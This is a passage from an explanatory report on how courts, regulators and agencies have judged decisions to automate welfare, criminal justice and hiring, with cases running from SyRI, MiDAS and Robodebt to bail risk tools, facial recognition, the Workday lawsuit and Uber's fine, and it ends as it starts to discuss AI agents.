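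Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life. The judges applied essentially the test Murray wants states to apply before they deploy a system. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so nobody could check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated against poor neighbourhoods, the only places agencies had used it.

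The court ruled on the state's justification, which it found too secret to test, and did not need to find that anyone had been wrongly accused. The ruling disappointed some opponents of this kind of surveillance because it leaves room for a similar system with a more open design. The government did not appeal.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system, in October 2013 to replace old technology, save money and catch more fraud. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could decide by itself that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS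 also spread quarterly earnings evenly across weeks, so it could make the same mistake as Robodebt.

The agency stopped fully automatic findings in 2015, after lawsuits and complaints, and later reviewed its decisions from the previous two years:

| Who found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

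Cases with staff involvement had far fewer errors, but a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is still indefensible. These cases may also have differed in kind from those without staff involvement, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

The courts dealt mainly with what the agency owed to the people it had accused. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of due process, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The litigation established that the agency could not take people's money without fair notice and a hearing, but no one had to defend the original decision to let software find fraud. Fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, so a mismatch between two records can show that something needs checking, but not that someone lied.

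### Austria's second opinion

Austria's public employment service wanted to spend its budget where it would do the most good, so it commissioned a statistical model that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Group A had at least a 66% chance of working for three months out of the next seven. Group C had less than a 25% chance of working for six months out of the next two years. Everyone else was in group B, which would get the most expensive help, such as training, while group C would get cheaper support.

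The service published one version of the model. It adds up weights for a person's characteristics to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

The model gave being a woman a weight of −0.14 and being over 50 a weight of −0.70. Each weight multiplies the predicted odds of finding work by *e* to the power of that weight, so being over 50 roughly halved them. Caring for a relative or child had a weight of −0.15, but only for women. When the model was accused of discrimination, Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, replied that it recorded disadvantages in the labour market and did not create them.

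That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it does not justify giving less to people with poor prospects, which is a policy about who deserves help. The model also sorted people by risk rather than by how much training would help them, so it couldn't show that the money would do the most good in group B.

Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, found that the service promoted the system as more objective than its counsellors, but also described it as only a second opinion that they could overrule. These claims conflict, because counsellors need a good reason to depart from a more objective judgment, while a mere second opinion can't bring much consistency. The service planned to monitor how counsellors used the system, and busy counsellors have little reason to overrule it.

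In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered the service to stop before it could launch the system nationwide. A court lifted the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly established how far the score would determine what counsellors did. The dispute was therefore about whether the "second opinion" was really the decision, and no judge had to rule on whether group C should get less support.

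### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa created its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the result of an automated check as final. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) explains that the social security agency automated the grant to streamline it. The system checks applicants against government databases and their bank records, and excludes those who appear to have an income above R624 a month.

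Bank records are a poor measure of income because the check could count a loan, or money received for someone else, as income, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). He reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. Automation can't explain the whole fall, since the 2022 regulations also initially lowered the income limit. Gaffley works for an organisation that has joined the court case to warn about such systems.

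The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and increase the grant over time. The judge, Leonard Twala, also held that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, according to *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026).

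The ruling therefore concerned the choice to automate as well as its results. The government made the digital route the only one, though it could have offered an online form alongside its offices and used the bank check to prompt questions instead of refusals.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The campaigners told them that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The Treasury mainly objects to paying more people, which is a separate matter from how the agency identifies them. If the state can afford only a certain number of grants, it can lower the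 limit openly and defend that in Parliament. A faulty check also saves money, but who loses out depends on its errors.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people now receive the SRD grant, which the government has extended until March 2028 while it waits to finalise a permanent replacement.

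### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while catching more mistakes and fraud. City staff built Smart Check to replace caseworkers' initial decision about whether an application needs investigating. Guo, Geiger and Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

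The city knew about the childcare affair and tried to avoid repeating it. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. Staff could see how much each characteristic contributed to a score. The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

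Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the difference largely disappeared. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also failed to reduce the number of investigations or to find problems better than caseworkers did.

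The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on development and another €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, had promised to stop if the model didn't work fairly, and he kept that promise.

The Participation Council objected to treating applicants as suspects. The pilot did not settle that objection, and the city would still have had to answer it if Smart Check had passed its tests. This weakens a criticism that could be made of the pilot, that it was an expensive way to learn what the council had already told the city for free. Supporters of automation can point out that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose own judgements may be biased, and that the pilot gave the city a reason to examine those judgements too.

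### Would a written justification have stopped them?

| System | What officials would have had to show | Probable effect of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A legal basis for averaging, and proof that a mismatch meant a debt | Would have stopped it, if outsiders had seen the 2014 advice |
| Dutch childcare model | Why nationality indicated risk | Would have removed nationality, but not the harsh repayments |
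| SyRI | That its benefits outweighed the intrusion | None: officials did argue this, and Parliament agreed |
| MiDAS | That it identified fraud correctly in past cases | Would have stopped automatic findings |
| Austria's model | That moving help away from group C did more good | Unclear, since the service openly defended that aim |
| South Africa's grant | How people without phones would apply, and how often the bank check was wrong | Would have changed the design, unless exclusion was the aim |
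| Smart Check | Fewer investigations without unfair errors | Did stop it |

These are judgements about what might have happened, and the one about MiDAS is the most likely to be right. If the agency had run the system on a few hundred old files and had staff check the results, it would almost certainly have noticed an error rate like the one it later found.

Robodebt is a harder case because it had a written justification. The Cabinet proposal gave a purpose, a cost saving and a false assurance about the law. If another form had been required, the same officials could have repeated the assurance there. The people who approved the scheme relied on the people who wanted it, and the Ombudsman later received misleading answers as well. A justification is more likely to stop a bad choice when someone with no stake in it can see the evidence, as the Participation Council and the city's outside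 experts could in Amsterdam.

The Robodebt measure became public in the May 2015 budget, sixteen months before its full launch. Governments have a reason to keep budget proposals secret until they announce them, but the department could have published its method and the legal advice between the announcement and the full launch. ACOSS wrote to the minister in December 2016, three months after the launch, and explained why averaging produced false debts. It could have done so before the full launch if anyone had shown it the plan.

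## How have choices to automate been judged in criminal justice?

Welfare agencies mostly automated to save money or catch fraud. American courts adopted risk scores for a more attractive reason. Judges were jailing many people before trial who would have caused no trouble if released. Researchers have since tested one widely used tool in randomised trials, so its effects can be compared with what the courts hoped for.

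### The promise of a bail algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to estimate how an algorithm would have handled bail. Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The researchers addressed this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who received similar mixes of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The records show how all 90 behaved. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

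At the same jailing rate, the algorithm's choices would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Missing a court date was the only risk that New York law told judges to consider.

Officials who saw such figures and changed nothing would have had to explain why. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm's choice always took effect. Courts gave the scores to judges as advice, so any benefit depended on how judges used them.

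### What happened when judges saw the scores

Kentucky made risk assessments a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million cases from before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. The share of people who actually left jail rose much less, and missed court dates and new crimes also increased. The same law told judges to favour release for people with low or moderate scores, so a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the instruction.

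Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to score their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags some people for a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA printout only if the number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

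In the first 1,891 cases, the PSA printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did next. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to test whether the PSA reduced mistakes. They defined a mistake as demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing someone without cash bail who then missed court or offended. The judge made mistakes at about the same rate with the PSA as without it.

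When the judge didn't see the tool's printout, the judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in about 30% of cases, usually because the tool's recommendation was harsher. Following the tool every time would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that comparison dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

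The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Griffin, Danser and colleagues report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024) that the court commissioners who made the decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, commissioners released 45% without requiring money when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

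Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would behave well with cash bail and badly without it. If so, improving the forecasts behind bail decisions could have had little effect on the outcome.

Dane County's commissioners were already more lenient than the PSA, so it could do little to increase releases. Judges in four Utah counties were much harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases there, which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18% of people without requiring cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 24% when they did. Even when they had it, they required cash bail in 72% of the cases where it recommended release.

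Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how much weight people give to different harms. Let *p₀* be the chance that someone offends if released without cash bail, and *p₁* the chance if the judge demands it. Count an offence after release without bail as a cost of 1, an offence despite bail as a cost of *k*, and the bail itself as a cost of *c*. In the simplest version of the framework that Imai and colleagues use, demanding bail is worthwhile when

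*p₀* − *k* × *p₁* > *c*

A conventional risk score covers only *p₀*, so a judge who relies on it alone effectively sets *k* to zero. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. A county that adopts the tool must therefore decide how bad it is to make an unconvicted person pay for release or stay in jail.

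Dane County's leaders handled the choice fairly well. The tool they chose had no measurable effect on crime or jail time, but they introduced it in a way that let them measure its effects. Other places can't assume they would get the same result, because the tool's accuracy varies. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a local study from South Dakota, found the scores poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests. It also found that they worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

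### A flag can mean different things in different counties

Wang and colleagues use the PSA, a pretrial tool, as an example of a shifting population. The tool was trained on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but violent reoffending in some places was less than a tenth as common as in that data. A score that marked someone as dangerous in the training data can mean very little in those places, even if the tool distinguishes between people just as well.

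Imagine a tool that flags 40% of the people who will commit a violent offence and 10% of those who won't. These are invented figures for 10,000 released defendants in each place:

| | Original data | Low-crime county |
|---|---|---|
| People who will commit a violent offence | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 900 | 990 |
| Share of flagged people who will offend | 31% | 4% |

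Judges in both counties see the same flag, but a judge who detains everyone with it will jail about 25 people in the second county to prevent one from committing a violent offence, compared with about three in the first. Something similar seems to have happened in Chicago. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that 99% of Cook County defendants whom the PSA marked as high risk for violence before trial did not go on to commit any.

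Defenders of the tool can reply that a 1% risk may still be several times that of other defendants, and that jail or supervision may have prevented some offences. Both points are fair, but a judge who sees only a flag can't weigh them. Before giving the flag to any judge, officials could have used past local cases to estimate the risk it indicated, and adjusted the recommendations to match.

### A risk score at sentencing

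Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and a judge who had seen his COMPAS risk scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the developer kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check how it had scored him.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed courts to keep using COMPAS on certain conditions. Judges must receive written warnings about the tool's limits, including concerns about racial bias. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

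Green argues that this reasoning is circular. The court praised risk scores for helping judges make better decisions, but it approved their use in Loomis's case because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. Scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any. Green adds that judges can't reliably limit a score's influence on them, because people often unknowingly give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights.

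The ruling isn't entirely circular, because it let judges consider scores when setting probation conditions, where the scores could make a practical difference. But Green's objection is hard to answer for the prison sentence itself. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with a tool it had doubts about. Green thinks the court should instead have looked harder at the tool's quality and at whether an algorithm should affect a sentence at all.

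An appeal over one man's sentence is an awkward place to audit a statewide system, and the appeal judges may reasonably have wanted to avoid doing so. But as a result, the state never had to explain in that case why it gave COMPAS scores to sentencing judges.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

A court in England and Wales came much closer to judging the choice to deploy a system in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used live facial recognition near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. He wasn't on a watchlist, and the police never stopped him because of a match.

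The Court of Appeal still ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force's data protection assessment had failed to deal with this properly. The force had also breached its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how its work might discriminate.

The force had never checked, either itself or through an independent tester, whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the supplier's secrecy didn't excuse the force from its own duty. An officer checked each match before acting, but the judges held that this wasn't enough, since people misidentify faces too.

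This ruling was about the choice to deploy the software, because it didn't depend on any mistaken match. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. Even if later tests had shown it to be fair, the force would have broken the law by deploying it without trying to find out whether it was biased.

The force could fix that failing and keep using facial recognition. The court had accepted that the intrusion on Bridges's privacy was proportionate, and it had not ruled out police use of the technology. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests that found no significant differences between groups at the settings police used, and the force announced that it would resume live facial recognition. Those results would not satisfy Green, who thinks police should not use facial recognition at all.

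### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and facial recognition software had wrongly matched a poor image from the shop's camera to Williams's driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photos.

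Green recounts that the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief later said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The detective investigated carelessly, so he was not simply an innocent person in a moral crumple zone, but he hadn't chosen the software. Police leaders in the American city with the largest share of Black residents had adopted it despite local opposition and evidence that such systems were less accurate on Black faces. The chief had estimated that it would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

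A defender of the software could reply that a tool that is wrong most of the time can still provide useful leads if detectives check them, which is true of many anonymous tips. That argument makes careful checking a condition of using the software, so the people who chose it had to make sure detectives did the checking.

Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams US$300,000 and change its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or solely because a witness picked the person from a photo line-up based on a match. The department also agreed to review past cases in which it had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. The settlement made the department answer for its procedures as well as for one detective's mistakes. It did not stop the department from using the software, and no judge ruled on whether police leaders should have adopted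 it.

### AI-drafted police reports

Police forces have also begun using generative AI to write reports. Axon, a company that makes body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report, which an officer edits and signs. The main argument for it is that it saves time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested this claim in a three-month trial and had decided by early 2025 not to adopt the product, because checking the drafts used up the time officers saved on writing. Because the software used only audio, it also left out things that officers had seen but not mentioned aloud.

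The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police forces in September 2024 that it would not accept reports drafted with AI. One draft it had seen referred to an officer who wasn't at the scene, and an officer who signed such a report would be certifying something false. The office could enforce its decision without a new law or a lawsuit, because a case can't go ahead until prosecutors accept the police reports.

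Both decisions concerned early versions of the technology. A newer model may draft reports well enough to save time, and Anchorage could find out by repeating its trial. The prosecutors' worry is harder to test, since a signed report is supposed to record what the officer remembers. A more fluent draft with fewer obvious mistakes could make the officer less likely to notice where it differs from her memory.

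## How have choices to automate been judged in employment?

A private company needs hardly anyone's agreement to buy hiring software, whereas a police force needs prosecutors to accept its reports. In most of the United States, the company can reject an applicant without giving a reason, and it can choose its staff by interview, test or software.

The main limit on employers' choices to automate is discrimination law, which mostly concerns who gets hired. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. Rejected applicants must first show that a particular practice excludes a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, at a significantly higher rate. In race and sex cases, the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win by pointing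 to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

That second stage resembles the justification that critics want from public agencies. But an employer whose software rejects every group at similar rates never reaches that stage, even if the software is bad at choosing staff.

One argument for leaving employers alone is that a firm that hires badly loses money and the people it rejects can apply elsewhere. But one vendor may supply thousands of employers, so someone its software misjudges could get the same result from many of them. Wang and colleagues want more justification where people can't go elsewhere, and a shared screening tool can put applicants in that position.

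### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was one of the first laws on hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Employers must publish ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, but not for age or disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

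A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group, so the audit can't show whether a tool chooses staff well or why the employer needed one. In the notice to candidates, the employer must explain how to request another selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors free to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can exclude some past data if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, draw on audits conducted under the law and on building software to automate them. Their concerns include the reliability of the data and which demographic groups the tests cover.

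Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing (Comptroller's announcement,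 reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department has promised improvements.

### When the vendor becomes the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications. He says that he met the requirements and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than any of the employers.

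Federal discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) accepted that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Workday had argued that, as a software vendor, it fell outside the law.

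Judge Rita Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty. The spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire, but Mobley alleged that Workday's software does. She also imagined a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. She dismissed Mobley's own intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts showing intent, but let his disparate impact claims continue.

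An agent normally acts under someone's control, but an employer can't see the rules inside Workday's software. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the test is the right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override them. An employer would need these same powers to answer for its choice to delegate, so it can't plausibly claim that the vendor left it powerless. Chang adds that the theory rests on the statute's wording and on common law. It should therefore survive the federal government's retreat since 2025 from enforcing disparate impact rules.

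In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The company argued that its software couldn't reject anyone unless the employer took some part. The court replied in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. One feature, for example, labels an applicant's match with a job "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

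Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reports, but the judge disagreed. In June she also refused to dismiss claims under California law (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

The court will next decide whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday claims there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections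 and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after they were rejected. They would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software made things worse. Workday's point about scoring is more serious, because software that never scored an applicant can't have caused her rejection.

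Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute, and stresses that each customer turns on and configures the features. If that's right, each employer chose for itself to delegate, but Mobley's original complaint did not name any of them. The case also doesn't test whether an employer was negligent in selecting the software. The applicants could win by proving a discriminatory effect that Workday can't justify, without any employer having to explain why it wanted software to rank applicants.

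### Houston's unverifiable scores

The US Constitution can also require public employers to follow fair procedures when they dismiss staff. Houston teachers had this right, and their union sued in 2014 over the school district's power to dismiss them based on their EVAAS scores. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let the fair-procedures claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The company behind EVAAS kept its method secret, and the district couldn't reproduce the scores.

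Smith rejected the teachers' other main argument, that EVAAS was such a poor measure that using it was irrational. The Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, so the district didn't have to prove that it had chosen well. But a purely procedural rule led the district to settle that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they could not verify, and paid US$237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

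### Uber's automatic suspensions

Teachers at a private school could not have brought that claim, because the constitutional guarantee applies only to governments. European data protection law also covers companies, and its limits on solely automated decisions led to one of the largest penalties in this area.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint from a French human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money through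 the platform.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million*, explain that the breaches took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped them. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and plans to appeal. The courts may still reduce or cancel the fine.

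The breach was in how Uber made the decisions, so the regulator did not have to prove that any particular driver was innocent. This comes closer to judging a choice to delegate than Local Law 144 does. But Uber could comply by adding a reviewer with real power to change the outcome, without showing that its fraud software was a good way to choose whom to suspect.

### A human must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or any other decision that harms them as much. This covers the self-employed as well as employees. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension or dismissal takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Staff who oversee its systems must have the training and authority to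 override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

A drawback of this rule is that the platform needs someone awake to block a driver's account if a stranger appears to be using it at three in the morning. A tired employee confirming a long queue of suspensions could also follow the rule's wording without serving its purpose, so the overseers' training and protection matter.

The directive also requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated monitoring or decision-making, or substantially change how they use it. Workers can then question the plan while the platform can still change it, though they can't veto it. None of the laws discussed above gives American job applicants or their representatives a comparable chance.

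Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so courts have had little opportunity to interpret the resulting laws. Because a directive does not normally bind private companies by itself, a suspended driver in a country that missed the deadline would generally have to rely on existing law, including the GDPR.

### An experiment with AI interviewers

Requiring people to do the work makes sense only if they do it well enough, and employers can test that. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

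The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. These figures count everyone who applied. Among people who started work, about the same share stayed for 30 days after either kind of interview. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those offered a choice picked the AI.

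This is good evidence for automating that interview. An employer that kept human interviewers because its recruiters were confident in them would have filled fewer jobs and turned away applicants who could have done the work. Transcripts suggested that the AI did better because it drew out more information relevant to the job.

However, the firm used AI only to interview applicants, and people still made the hiring decisions. The results therefore can't show what would have happened if software had also rejected applicants, and those who chose the AI interviewer were not agreeing to be rejected by software. The experiment also covered only one firm and entry-level jobs, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. It would be safer for another employer to run a similar experiment, randomly assigning some of its own applicants to an AI interviewer before it switches, than to assume it would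 get the same results.

### What workers need when a system decides

The recruiters in that experiment still had the final say, but many people who work with AI systems don't. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), and found AI systems in three roles:

| Role of the system | Example | Who decides | What workers need |
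|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags possible problems on a scan for a radiologist | The worker | Ways to check its suggestions |
| Arbiter | Approves or refuses a loan, which a banker explains to the customer | The system | Reasons and alternatives they can pass on |
| Manager | Sets the shifts for a restaurant or shop | The system, in practice | Ways to inspect, challenge and discuss its patterns over time |

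A feature that is useful in one job can therefore be useless in another. An explanation helps a radiologist decide whether to trust a flag. A banker can't change the refusal, so he needs an explanation his customer will understand and some idea of what she could do next. A crew member who keeps getting bad shifts learns little from an explanation of one week's rota, and needs to see whether the system treats her differently from her colleagues.

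Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain answerable for outcomes that a system now decides. It resembles the moral crumple zone but doesn't require an accident. The banker faces it whenever he has to defend a refusal made by software that someone else in the bank chose.

The sample is small, and each role came from a different field. Doctors, for example, may want to check a system's suggestions because they are trained experts, and not only because they keep the final decision. An employer can still consider the three roles before it buys a system. If recruiters must explain rejections that software has effectively made, the employer should find out whether the vendor will give reasons they can repeat to an applicant. If the vendor won't, the recruiters need the time and authority to reconsider the application.

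## What changes when the system is an agent that acts on its own?

An employer that buys screening software chooses once to use it for one kind of decision, and can record its reasons once. Choices to delegate to AI agents are harder to track. People set an agent's goals in ordinary language, and the agent may use a web browser, a payment account or a company's files to pursue them. In an office where everyone has an agent, staff may choose to delegate something dozens of times a day without anyone approving a project. Consumers do the same at home, with no manager or auditor.

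The goals can also be very open-ended. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, borrows an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman: a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The user leaves the agent to decide what to sell, which customers to target and how to advertise, and the agent may pass some of that work to other agents the user has never heard of.

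### The task, the permission or the policy

A forum holding someone to account for using an agent could examine each task, the permissions the agent had, or the organisation's policy on what staff may delegate.

There are too many tasks to examine each one, although that would be the most precise approach. A caseworker who had to justify each request to summarise a file would soon stop using the agent or start copying out the same justification. It is also hard to judge a task's risks from its wording. An agent that can send and delete messages could do a lot of damage while carrying out a harmless-sounding request like "Sort out my inbox".

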